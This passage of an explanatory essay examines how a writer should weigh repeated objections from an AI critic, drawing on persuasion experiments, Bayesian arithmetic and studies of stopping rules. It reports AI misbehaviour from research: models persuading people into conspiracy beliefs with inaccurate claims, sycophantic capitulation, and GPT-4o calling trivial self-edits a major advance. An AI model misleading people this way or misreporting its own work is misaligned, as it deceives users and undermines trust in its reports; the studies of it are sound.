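Moore and colleagues warn that repeatedly asking for a rating may itself steady people's answers. Still, *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) found a similar levelling off over five turns. In its control condition, people's acceptance of the AI's argument rose after the first turn but did not clearly differ between the third and fourth turns or between the fourth and fifth. In other conditions, people's acceptance rose at once when a second AI in the conversation came to accept the argument, so a late turn can evidently still change people's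 positions if something new happens in it.

Moore and colleagues found that ordinary models simulate people poorly. The models' positions moved about 8 points more when the persuader just repeated that the claim was true or false than when GPT-5 gave them arguments. This makes it harder to study dozens of rounds cheaply by using models in place of people.

### Four conversations over four weeks

In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026), 770 Italian participants each had four ten-turn conversations, a week apart, with the same model and on the same topic, such as climate change. Their conviction in their initial stance stayed largely stable from week to week.

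However, participants rated their conviction only after each conversation, so a large shift in the first ten turns followed by three steady weeks would look the same as no shift at all. Participants also did much of the criticising. The platform offered them ready-made replies such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?", which may have helped them keep their own view.

### What a conversation adds to a single message

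If people change their views mostly at the start of a conversation, a single message should persuade them nearly as well as the whole conversation. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports three experiments that tested this, among other things. The experiments included 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once, for a total of 76,977 participations. British adults rated a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 models that was trying to persuade them, and rated the statement again. Some participants read a 200-word message from the model instead.

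| Shift compared with a control group (points) | One message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.1 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 10.5 |

The conversations averaged seven turns and shifted people's positions about 50% more than one short message did. So the later turns added to the shift, but much less per turn than the first message.

A single message may be enough to reduce belief in a conspiracy theory. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) replaced a conversation with one message tailored to the reasons each person had given for believing a theory, and belief still fell. An AI that is given someone's reasons in advance can answer them all at once, whereas in an ordinary conversation it may need several turns to find them out.

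The amount of information may matter more than the number of turns. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI changed people's positions more than champion debaters did. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its conversations lasted as many turns as before, but its effect fell from about 14 points to about 10, no larger than that of debaters who had trained against it.

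The restricted AI kept about 70 percent of its effect with less than a fifth of the words, so extra words also bring diminishing returns. Costello and colleagues found no substantial loss when they roughly halved the length of the AI's replies, but only 137 people were in the shorter condition. They had planned the group sizes to detect a halving of the effect and could easily have missed a 30 percent drop.

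For Mara, this suggests that a later round is worth reading if it brings facts or reasons she has not seen. The experiments give little reason to expect much from another round if the critic is only rephrasing its main points.

### More claims and less accuracy

In the experiments reported in *Science*, the researchers gave the models one of eight instructions on how to persuade, such as to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values. The most effective instruction was to supply facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the instruction only to be as persuasive as possible.

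Each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasiveness between the experimental conditions. Because the researchers assigned the AI's instructions at random, this is stronger evidence of a causal effect than an ordinary correlation. But an instruction to use facts changes more than the number of claims, so the claims may not explain the whole effect.

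Conversations with more claims also tended to be less accurate. Another model checked the claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate, but the share fell when the most persuasive models received the instruction to use facts:

| Claims rated accurate (percent) | Other instructions | Told to use facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
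| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 78 | 62 |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70 | 56 |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82 | 72 |

In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction, the AI made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30 percent were inaccurate. Across all conversations, the average was 5.6 claims, and 16 percent were inaccurate. People talking to the most persuasive combinations therefore saw about seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one in the average conversation.

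The errors do not seem to be what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to make many factual claims runs out of well-supported ones and starts using weaker ones.

A critic that has to produce ten more objections to a good draft is in a similar position. The length of the list could lower Mara's confidence even if the later objections are poor. But many objections contain no checkable fact, and nobody has tested whether an objection like "you have not ruled out other explanations" has the same effect as a statistic.

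### What is left after a month

In the first of the *Science* experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o about politics. Between 36 and 42 percent of the original shift in their views remained.

An edit stays in the text even if the change in belief behind it fades. Suppose a critique lowers Mara's confidence from 90 to 60 percent, and she rewrites her sentence to match. If 40 percent of the drop remains a month later, she is back at 78 percent, but her published column still has the wording she chose at 60. A writer who revises right after reading objections may be recording her confidence at its lowest point.

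The fading is a reason to wait before revising only if the objection was weak. If the objection was correct, the fading is a loss, and it is better to fix the sentence while the reason is fresh.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with an AI had reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories they found convincing. The reductions were 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, far larger than psychologists usually get from a correction. This suggested that evidence can change such beliefs, but the AI had always argued against the theory, so it could have succeeded because it was right or because it was good at arguing.

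*Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments designed to separate these explanations. In total, 2,724 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. The researchers then randomly assigned GPT-4o to argue for or against each person's theory.

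| Average change in belief (points) | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.8 | −11.2 |

In the first two experiments, the AI raised belief on average about as much as it lowered it, and the standard safeguards made no clear difference. But in the first experiment, 16 percent of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 8 percent when it argued for it. Arguments for a theory more often produced a small change, as if people had concluded that it might contain some truth.

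People judged the arguments poorly. They rated the case for the conspiracy as stronger than the case against it (4.1 vs. 3.8 on a five-point scale) and said it gave them more new information. A writer who keeps the objections that seem strongest and newest to her may therefore be keeping the wrong ones.

When the AI was told to be accurate, it did not really promote the theory in about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote one. In those conversations, it often began by supporting the theory and ended up arguing against it as it brought in accurate facts. Even when it did promote the theory, it was much less persuasive than without the instruction to be accurate.

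The AI still raised belief somewhat, although its claims were now as accurate as those on the other side. It could choose suggestive facts and leave out the context. Mara was misled in this way in her third round, though nobody intended it. A true remark that income and happiness are only weakly linked led her to write that no link had been shown. To avoid this mistake, she needed to check whether each objection contradicted her sentence, as well as whether it was true.

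The researchers then told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 17.7 points, to slightly below its starting level. However, participants received this correction immediately, whereas a writer who gives up a true claim after a misleading objection isn't told that it was misleading and may never look for the rebuttal.

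### Doubt without reversal

An average shift of 12 points could mean that everyone became a little less sure or that a few people switched sides. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between the two. In the study, 304 people rated a series of claims, half factual and half matters of opinion. After rating each claim, they read one AI response and rated the claim again. The AI was always right about the factual claims. On matters of opinion, it supported the person's view as often as it opposed it.

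In 21.0 percent of all trials, people reversed their view to match the AI's. In another 9.0 percent, they kept their view but held it less strongly. These shares include trials in which the AI agreed with the person and there was nothing to reverse. It disagreed in about 43 percent of trials, so we can estimate what happened in those:

| Response when the AI disagreed | Approximate share of trials |
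|---|---|
| Reversed their view | 48% |
| Kept their view but became less sure | 21% |
| Did not move, or moved away from the AI | 31% |

By this count, disagreement led people to doubt their position without reversing it about one time in five, and to reverse it more than twice as often. The reversal rate was similar in the study with the debaters, where 48 percent of the people who at first opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI.

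The line between doubt and reversal is somewhat arbitrary, though. Wu and colleagues did not let people choose the midpoint of 50, so everyone had to take a side. Someone who moved from 55 to 45 counts as reversed, while someone who moved four times as far, from 95 to 55, counts only as less sure. Some of the people who reversed may therefore have become undecided, although a good number moved by around 50 points.

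People reversed their views more often when the AI gave several facts and sources, and when it stated its view plainly instead of hedging. Emphatic phrases such as "undoubtedly" moved ratings further than hedged wording did, but did not clearly produce more reversals. People who were more confident in their view at the start moved less.

People moved away from the AI's position in 19.3 percent of all trials, but much of this reflected misunderstanding of that position rather than the entrenchment that earlier research mostly failed to find. The share fell to 12.2 percent when movement was measured against what people thought the AI had said, and that figure includes changes as small as one point on the slider.

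When a writer comes to doubt a claim without reversing her position, the change is easy to miss in her draft. If Mara's confidence in her sentence falls from 95 to 55 percent, she still thinks it is more likely true than not and may leave it unchanged. If she adds a hedge, readers could mistake it for routine caution, even though she has lost most of her confidence. The drop would show only in her own confidence ratings from before and after the critique.

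### From persuasion to critique

None of these people had asked an AI to find faults in a draft they had written. *Just the Facts*, by Costello and colleagues, does the most to address this gap because it changed one feature of the conspiracy conversations at a time. Across two experiments with 2,193 Americans, belief still fell substantially when the researchers instructed the AI to inform people rather than persuade them. It also fell when people knew in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, and when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate. The effect shrank substantially only when the AI could not use facts and arguments.

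A critic can therefore change Mara's mind without trying to. If it supplies relevant facts, most of the effect should carry over. Knowing that she asked for faults may not protect her, since knowing the AI's aim did not protect the participants.

But most of these participants' beliefs were very poorly supported, so the AI had plenty of good evidence against them, and moving towards its position was usually an improvement. A critic of a true and well-supported sentence has much less good evidence to offer. We don't know whether knowing the critic's aim would help people resist weak objections to a true claim, which is the protection Mara needs.

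The persuaders also gave people a definite conclusion to adopt, whereas a critic's list of faults gives Mara only reasons to doubt her sentence. Critique therefore seems likely to produce more doubt and fewer reversals than Wu and colleagues found, though no experiment has compared critique with persuasion.

Asking for criticism could make a person more or less responsive to it. Someone who wants to improve a draft has a reason to act on criticism, whereas a participant in a persuasion study can ignore the arguments and still be paid. But a person who requests comments may treat them as suggestions to pick from, as the conference reviewers did when they adopted fewer than a fifth of the AI's comments. She can also argue back, and an ordinary model may then withdraw its criticism, while most of the persuaders had instructions to keep arguing their side.

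In a direct test, researchers would give writers claims known to be true or false and randomly assign each writer an AI that only lists faults, one that judges whether the claim is true, or one that argues for the opposite. The writers would rate their confidence and revise their text after every round. If the fault-finding AI lowered confidence in true and false claims equally, its later rounds would make writers more hesitant but no better informed.

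## How much repeated objections from one model should count

Suppose Mara is 80 percent confident that, on average, happiness keeps rising with income well past $75,000 a year. She asks a model five times what is wrong with this claim and gets an objection each time. The conversation experiments suggest that her confidence will fall. How far it should fall depends on how often the model objects to true claims and whether the later objections add anything to the first.

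### One objection

An objection is evidence against a claim only if the critic objects more often to false claims than to true ones. Suppose a critic objects to 90 percent of false claims and 70 percent of true ones (invented rates). Mara brings it 100 claims. She is 80 percent sure of each and well calibrated, so 80 are true.

| | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 80 | 20 | 80% |
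| Critic objects | 56 | 18 | 76% |
| Critic finds no fault | 24 | 2 | 92% |

One objection should therefore lower her confidence from 80 to about 76 percent.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. At 80 percent, the odds that the claim is true are 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio for an objection is the probability of an objection if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, which is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Multiplying 4 by 0.78 gives odds of about 3.1 to 1, or a probability of 76 percent.

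The drop is small because the critic objects to most true claims too. If a critic objects to everything, its objections have a likelihood ratio of 1, and Mara should stay at 80 percent however often it objects. A request such as "what is wrong with this?" pushes a model toward objecting to everything.

Mara could estimate the rates by giving the critic 40 sentences on a subject she knows well, half of them true, and making the same request each time. If it objects to 14 of the true ones and 18 of the false ones, its rates are roughly those in the table. If it objects to all 40, its objection to her column is no evidence of an error.

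### Five objections

If the five objections are independent evidence, Mara can multiply the odds by 0.78 five times. They are independent if one objection doesn't make another more likely, both among true claims and among false ones. If the later objections only repeat the first, she should multiply once.

| Objections so far | Confidence if all are independent | Confidence if the rest repeat the first |
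|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 76% |
| 2 | 71% | 76% |
| 3 | 65% | 76% |
| 4 | 59% | 76% |
| 5 | 53% | 76% |

The 100 claims show why the two columns differ. Five independent critics would all object to about 13 of the 80 true claims and 12 of the 20 false ones, so a claim that draws all five objections is nearly as likely to be false as true. But if one critic makes the same objection five times, all 74 claims it objected to once draw five objections, and 76 percent of those claims are true. If Mara is only 53 percent confident that such a claim is true, she is underconfident by more than 20 points.

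Most real conversations fall somewhere between these extremes. When Mara asks what else is wrong, the critic may raise a different point, but it would probably have done so even if her claim were true. Suppose that, once it has objected, it objects again to 95 percent of true claims and 98 percent of false ones. Four more objections would then lower her confidence from 76 to 73 percent. The number of objections matters much less than the difference between how often the critic objects to false claims and how often it objects to true ones.

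Even a critic's first objection can repeat something the person has already considered. Mara may have already thought about the weak correlation between income and happiness before settling on 80 percent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats her own information and the AI's as independent when they overlap. She counts the shared part twice, and the resulting error grows with the overlap. If the critic learned about happiness research from the same papers Mara read, its objections may largely repeat doubts she had already taken into account.

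### Why a predictable fall in confidence is a mistake

The critic's response sorts Mara's 100 claims into two groups without changing how many are true. Her average confidence should therefore be the same after the critique as before:

0.74 × 76% + 0.26 × 92% = 80%

Here 0.74 is the chance that the critic objects and 0.26 is the chance that it finds no fault. A person's confidence before seeing the evidence must equal the average of what it might become afterwards, weighted by how likely each outcome is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, calls this rule *Conservation of Expected Evidence*.

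The rule allows Mara to expect her confidence in the claim to fall most of the time. Three times in four it will fall by about 4 points, and one time in four it will rise by about 12, so the changes cancel out on average. If she counts objections against the claim, the rule requires her to count silence in its favor.

Yudkowsky's example of someone breaking the rule comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. A bad life counted as proof of guilt, and so did a good one, because witches were said to pretend to be virtuous. A judge who reasons like this could become more certain of guilt before hearing any evidence. Similarly, if Mara loses confidence in her sentence when the critic attacks it, and would have lost confidence in the opposite sentence if the critic had attacked that, she is responding to the critic's habits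 rather than to anything about happiness.

Double-counting breaks the rule as well. Suppose the critic gives the same verdict in all five rounds and Mara treats each as independent. She ends at 53 percent if it objects and 99.9 percent if it finds no fault. Weighted by the probability of each verdict, these average 65 percent, so she could predict before the first round that her confidence would fall by about 15 points on average. If she has a good reason to expect that fall, she should already be at 65 percent, and otherwise she is wrong to update this way.

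Mara's mistake may be her starting confidence. If she knows that only two thirds of the claims she calls 80 percent certain turn out to be true, she can reasonably expect a good critic to lower her confidence. But then she should lower it herself before the conversation starts. She can find out which mistake she is making only by checking some of her old claims against the facts.

The rule also applies only while the claim stays the same. If Mara changes "more money goes with more happiness" to "more money may go with more happiness in some settings", she can predict that she should be more confident in the new claim, since a weaker claim is more likely to be true. She still has no reason to expect her confidence in the original claim to drift.

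*Martingale Score* (2025) uses the same principle to measure irrational updating in language models. It tests whether a model's initial confidence predicts the direction in which its confidence will move, which it should not do for a rational reasoner. Mara could run a similar test by recording her confidence in a few dozen claims before and after critique. She would also need to check the average change. If she lowered her confidence in every claim by 15 points, the drop would be predictable, but the test would miss it because the drop would not vary with her initial confidence.

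The philosopher Brian Skyrms discusses a related theorem about decisions in *The Value of Knowledge*. Someone who updates correctly can never expect free information to make her decisions worse, because she can ignore whatever turns out to be irrelevant. A critique takes time, so it may still not be worth hearing. But if Mara expects five rounds to worsen her judgement, apart from the effects of time and fatigue, she must also expect to misread what she hears.

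### When a new argument counts for itself

So far the calculation uses only the fact that the critic objected. But an objection also has content, and the merit of that content doesn't depend on who raises it. If a critic that always objects points out an arithmetic error, Mara should still check the sum and correct any mistake.

This reply succeeds when she can check the argument, and when an equally good argument would have been hard to find if her claim were true. Suppose the critic says that the largest study on the subject contradicts her claim, and she checks and finds that it does. If this happens with 10 percent of true claims and 50 percent of false ones, her confidence should fall from 80 to 44 percent, which is a larger drop than five independent objections would justify. This happened with her original $75,000 claim. Once she had found Killingsworth's data, it no longer mattered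 that a model had told her about them.

The reply fails if the critic could have found an equally good objection to a true claim. On a subject with hundreds of studies, at least one will probably disagree with any given conclusion. If the critic can find a contrary study for 90 percent of true claims and 98 percent of false ones, a real study that contradicts Mara should lower her confidence only from 80 to 79 percent. She would learn more from knowing how many studies support each side, or that the contrary study is better than the rest.

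A fluent argument that she can't check is even weaker evidence, because models can write one for almost anything. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to argue for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.1 refused in 0.1 percent of cases. Llama-3.1-8B refused in 41 percent, but about as often on questions it could answer correctly as on those it couldn't. So neither a model's willingness to argue for an answer nor its refusal is much evidence of which answer is right.

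Bad arguments are easier to spot in some subjects than in others. When the models read these arguments, they gave up correct answers 21 percent of the time in elementary mathematics, compared with 81 percent on questions about moral disputes. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that mathematical answers are easier to verify, while questions open to interpretation leave more room for a plausible case on the wrong side. Claims in a newspaper column are often open to interpretation too.

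Mara can ask whether each objection would work equally well against the opposite sentence. "People may misjudge their own moods" is true, but it would apply just as much if she had written that money and happiness are unrelated. It should make her less sure of anything this research finds, but it doesn't favour one finding over the other. "The study sampled only employed Americans" limits how far she can generalise. Neither objection supports her third revision, which denied that research had shown the link.

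### How people treat repeated messages

The economists DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call the failure to allow for repetition "persuasion bias". In their model, people talk to each other repeatedly and treat what they hear as new each time. Someone's influence then depends on how well connected they are as well as on how accurate they are, because a well-connected person's opinion reaches others repeatedly by several routes. The model describes what would happen if people made this mistake, so it can't show how often they do.

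Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann tested for the mistake directly in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). Participants estimated how many items were in an imaginary container and earned more for accurate estimates. Four computers each produced an independent, noisy estimate. One group saw all four estimates, while the other saw computer A's estimate and three averages, each combining A's estimate with that of one other computer. Participants knew how the averages were calculated, so they could work out the original four estimates.

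In one task, the four computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Someone who takes these at face value and averages them gets about 9.9, because A's high estimate is part of all four. (The true number was 10, so here double-counting happened to give the better answer.)

Enke and Zimmermann scored each person's answers on a scale where 0 means correcting fully for the overlap and 1 means ignoring it. The median was 0.68 among the 47 people who saw overlapping reports and 0.05 among the 47 who did not. The first group earned 10.25 euros on average, and the second earned 12.92. Tripling the stakes made no difference, and people did not improve over the ten tasks.

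If Mara gave each repeated objection 68 percent of the weight of a new one, five would lower her confidence to about 61 percent instead of 76. This estimate is rough because the 68 percent comes from a task about averaging numbers. Her task could be harder, since nobody has told her which objections overlap, and a model can word the same point in five different ways.

Participants also varied widely around the median. When the researchers divided them statistically into two types, about 17 percent corrected for the overlap almost perfectly, while the other 83 percent largely ignored it. In a simpler version of the task, the median fell to zero. According to *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, most people had the skills to get the right answer, and drawing their attention to the overlap had large effects. If that carries over to critiques, Mara could avoid much of the problem by grouping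 objections that make the same point before deciding how much to change her mind.

In an earlier version of the paper, Enke and Zimmermann (2013) gave people newspaper articles reporting two overlapping forecasts of German economic growth, and again found that people neglected the overlap. But they note that Corazzini and colleagues got mixed results when they tested persuasion bias in a social network experiment.

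Language models seem to handle exact repetition better. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on messages about the answers to arithmetic problems. The models largely discounted a second copy of the same message. A different message that agreed with the first influenced them, but less than the first had. People might also find it easy to ignore an identical copy, but an old objection in new words is harder for both people and models to discount.

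### What the critic's agreement is worth

Mara can also answer an objection, and the critic may then withdraw it. The withdrawal supports her claim only if the critic is more likely to withdraw objections to true claims than to false ones.

After the first objection, she is 76 percent confident in her claim. Suppose that after she replies, the critic withdraws 80 percent of its objections to true claims and 40 percent of its objections to false ones. Her confidence should then rise to 86 percent if the critic withdraws its objection and fall to 51 percent if it doesn't. If the critic instead withdraws 60 percent of its objections to true and false claims alike, her confidence should stay at 76 percent whether or not it withdraws this one.

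Models often abandon correct answers when shown a bad argument. Nikeghbal and colleagues had each model answer questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. When an answer was right, they showed the model an argument for a wrong option, without any social pressure such as "I think you're mistaken". The most stable model, Qwen3.5-35B, abandoned 17.5 percent of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4 percent, and Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 97.3 percent. Ten-sentence arguments worked hardly better on average than single sentences. All the models answered without extended reasoning, and newer ones may keep their correct answers more often.

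These figures limit how much a withdrawal can count as evidence, if a critic gives up a correct objection as easily as the same model gives up a correct answer. A critic that behaves like Llama-3.1-8B would yield to a false reply 97 percent of the time. Even if it always yielded to a true one, the likelihood ratio would be at most 1.03, and Mara should stay at 76 percent. With GPT-5.1's rate, the ratio could be as high as 4.3, enough to raise her to 93 percent. Both ratios would be lower if the models sometimes resist true replies, which Nikeghbal and colleagues did not test.

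In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta had nine models judge material such as possibly toxic statements and possibly AI-written texts, then disagreed with each verdict, whatever it was, for up to ten turns. Fixed forms of pressure changed 25 to 71 percent of verdicts, and another model that adapted its arguments to the conversation changed 62 to 91 percent. The researchers had chosen borderline cases. On an ordinary sample for one task, the fixed forms of pressure changed 5 to 13 percentage points fewer verdicts, while the adaptive model changed about as many as before.

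Where there was a correct label, 56 to 63 percent of the verdict changes under fixed pressure moved away from it, as did 70 percent of those under the adaptive persuader. The models therefore became less accurate overall. A change of verdict can still be evidence that the original was wrong. Suppose 80 of 100 verdicts start out right, and pressure changes 20 of them, 12 for the worse and 8 for the better. Only 15 percent of the right verdicts changed, compared with 40 percent of the wrong ones, so a model that gave in was more likely to have been wrong than one that didn't. If only 60 of the 100 start out right, the same changes affect 20 percent of each group, and giving in is no evidence of whether the original verdict was right. Borderline cases may be closer to the second example.

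The pattern over turns also fits how much a repeated objection should count. Repeating one mild expression of doubt had almost no further effect after the second turn. The adaptive persuader kept changing verdicts through all ten turns, perhaps because it could keep raising new points. Those additional changes aren't a sign of better evidence, since the verdict changes it caused were the most likely to be for the worse.

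A critic's instructions also strongly affect how easily it gives in, as the objective and flattering versions in the email study showed. Mara may not know which version her critic resembles.

The critic can also drift during a long conversation. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had pairs of models debate moral dilemmas and safety questions for ten rounds. Afterwards, GPT-5 changed its answer in 54.7 percent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 24.9 percent. In a related test where one model only tried to persuade the other, most of the change in stated answers came early. The dilemmas had no agreed answers, so these changes can't count as gains or losses in accuracy, but they show that a critic in the tenth round may judge a sentence differently because of the preceding debate.

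When a person and a model argue, the model may change its position more than the person does. Jiang, Guo and colleagues, in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, recruited 266 people and assigned GPT-4o to oppose each person's view on a controversial topic. After at least ten minutes of debate, the standard version of the chatbot had changed its position by an average of 1.2 points on a five-point scale. The gap between the two sides shrank from 3.5 points to 1.7, with the model ending up nearer the middle on average, not on the person's side. People changed by 0.87 points, but those in a control group who only read an opposing statement changed by 0.75, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

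This is consistent with the experiments in which AI persuaded people. The control group had also seen a case against their view and could search the web, so the comparison shows only that debating added little to reading and reflecting. The study also measured change regardless of direction, so ordinary wavering counted as change in both groups.

The model's shifts in position are harder to attribute to good arguments, because it had to oppose people on either side of each question and tended to move towards whoever it was talking to. If two columnists with opposite views on a topic each argued with it for ten minutes, both might think they had mostly persuaded it.

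Two theoretical papers show how someone who takes such agreement at face value could become too confident. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), a user states a hypothesis and the AI supplies examples chosen to fit it. The user wrongly assumes that the examples are a fair sample but otherwise updates correctly, and so becomes more certain of the hypothesis whether or not it is true. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), the AI supports whatever view the user has just expressed, without steering them toward a particular conclusion. A user who believes it is impartial can still become confident of something false.

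Mara could therefore lose confidence in a true claim by counting one critic's objection five times, then argue back and regain too much confidence when the same critic withdraws it. To test how much the critic's agreement should count, she could start a new conversation, wait for an objection she knows is correct, and answer it with a plausible reply she knows is false. If the critic withdraws this objection as readily as it withdrew the first after her honest reply, she should return to the confidence she had before it agreed with her.

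A lack of objections should be interpreted with the same care. If a critic found no fault when it first read a sentence, that would be good evidence for the claim, enough to raise confidence from 80 to 92 percent in the example. But if the objections stop after five rounds of revision, the sentence has changed. The critic may have nothing left to attack because the writer has added so many qualifications that the sentence hardly claims anything. In that case, the lack of objections is a reason to trust the weaker sentence, but it shouldn't change confidence in her original claim.

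## When to stop asking for critique

A model can nearly always produce another list of objections, so a writer needs a rule for when to stop asking. Most tests of such rules use models as both writer and critic. These tests are good evidence of how much work each rule saves, but weaker evidence of whether a person's text would become more accurate.

### A fixed number of rounds

The simplest rule is to choose the number of rounds, say two, before starting. This limits the time spent, and a tired writer doesn't have to decide when to stop. It also fits the evidence that early rounds bring most of the change. In *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026), three models revised computer programs ten times, and most of the improvement came in the first three or four revisions.

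But the right number of rounds varies from draft to draft. In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, Shrivastava (2026) had a small model write six drafts of an answer to each of 60 questions, with criticism between drafts. Shrivastava then applied several stopping rules to the same saved drafts, so chance differences in the writing can't explain why the rules' results differed.

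| Rule | Average number of drafts | Tokens compared with six drafts | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first draft | 1 | −86% | 0.700 |
| Stop at three drafts | 3 | −53% | 0.671 |
| Stop when the text stabilises | 3.9 | −38% | 0.666 |
| Stop when the critic approves | 6 | 0% | 0.670 |
| Always write six drafts | 6 | – | 0.670 |
| Pick the best draft in hindsight | 2.7 | +170% | 0.785 |

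The first draft's small lead could be due to chance, and short factual answers leave little to improve. But on these questions, asking for any fixed number of critiques was wasted effort.

The last row probably overstates how much better the best drafts were than the ones the rules chose. The same small model wrote and scored the drafts, and its scores were noisy. The highest of six noisy scores will look good even if all six drafts are equally good.

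### When the critic has no objections

A discerning critic's silence is evidence for a claim, but a writer who waits for the critic's approval may stop at once or never, depending on the critic. In Shrivastava's experiment, the critic never approved an answer before the limit of six drafts. In *ATLAS* (2026), the critic usually approved the first draft, so revision ended after a single check on most questions.

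Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, found similar differences when six models rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions that shape a model's behavior. Each model could keep revising or declare that it had finished. Two Claude models declared that they had finished in all 18 of their runs, while GPT-4o did so in one of nine. One GPT-4o run reached 101 versions. In version 50, GPT-4o mostly replaced adjectives and headings, changing "Adaptive" to "Dynamic", for example, but described the change as a major advance. System prompts differ from newspaper columns, but a model that keeps making changes like these would be a poor judge of when a column is finished.

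A writer can also cause the problem by accident. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 assessed a sound business argument. It claimed the argument had a flaw in all ten tries when it had notes saved from a student's request for strict grading, and in none of ten tries without any memory of the user. If Mara once asked her critic to be harsh and it saved that request, it may never run out of objections.

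The best evidence on whether an AI critic's approval is correct comes from mathematics, where human experts checked the results. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one copy of GPT-5.5-Pro writes proofs and another criticises them. The critic remembers earlier drafts, but a fresh critic with no memory of them must also approve the final one. On one problem, the critic with memory approved an incomplete proof seven times, and the fresh critic rejected it every time. On another, a critic accepted a proof that the experts rejected. On a third, the critic rejected every version, although the experts judged the final proof correct but in need of minor revisions.

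Starting a new conversation is therefore a useful check on approval, but neither approval nor rejection settles whether the text is right.

### When the objections repeat

An objection that Mara has already considered adds almost no evidence when it comes up again, so she has good reason to stop asking once objections repeat. But repetition doesn't justify dismissing an objection, because a real fault also keeps coming up until someone fixes it. For example, the system that Schmitt and colleagues built often got stuck trying to fix the same gap in a proof.

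It is an equally bad reason to give in. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes more than 80 AI agents that unanimously agreed the encryption software OpenSSL had a security flaw, even though some of them had been assigned to attack that claim. A single practical test showed that the flaw did not exist. Mara should check a repeated objection once, act on what she finds, and then leave it alone.

Waiting for objections to repeat can also take longer than it should. Chang (2026), in *A Harness Reducing over-Defensive Writing in Agents by Isolating Objections*, found that two AI reviews of the same text overlapped by only about 60 percent. Suppose each review raises ten objections and six are the same. If the critic draws at random from a fixed pool, the pool contains about 10 × 10 / 6, or 17 objections. The first two reviews cover 14 of them, and a third would add one or two more. Critics raise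 some objections more often than others, so the real pool is probably larger and new objections would keep appearing for longer, even if neither the draft nor the evidence had changed.

### When the text stabilises

If a new round hardly alters the wording, the next one probably won't either. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 polish 50 scientific abstracts ten times, with instructions to keep every claim. They called an abstract stable once two revisions in a row had each changed less than 2 percent of the characters and less than 3 percent of the length. Every abstract became stable, on average after two or three revisions. A different model compared versions of ten abstracts and detected no change in meaning.

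This rule is safe for polishing but not for critique. A 200-word abstract has about 1,400 characters, so the 2 percent limit allows 28 to change, and adding "not" can reverse a claim by changing only four. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) points out that two very similar versions can share the same omission. The text may also keep changing. GPT-4o kept replacing about 30 percent of the distinct words in its system prompts, and when Liao and colleagues had models respond to reviews, the paragraphs were still growing in the third round.

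### When expected harm outweighs expected recoveries

Hammar and colleagues consider another round worthwhile if the expected improvement outweighs the resources it uses. Their models revised programs, could run and score each version for correctness, speed and memory use, and always kept the best one so far. Better programs had less to gain from another revision, while each revision used about the same resources. Under those conditions, the best policy is to stop as soon as the score passes a threshold. On 50 new problems, this rule did better than any fixed number of revisions from one to six, for all three models.

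If a revision makes a program worse, the test score shows it and the system returns to the earlier version, so the bad revision costs at most a cent. Mara has no such score for a column, which can get worse without anyone noticing, so she also has to count the harm a bad revision could do.

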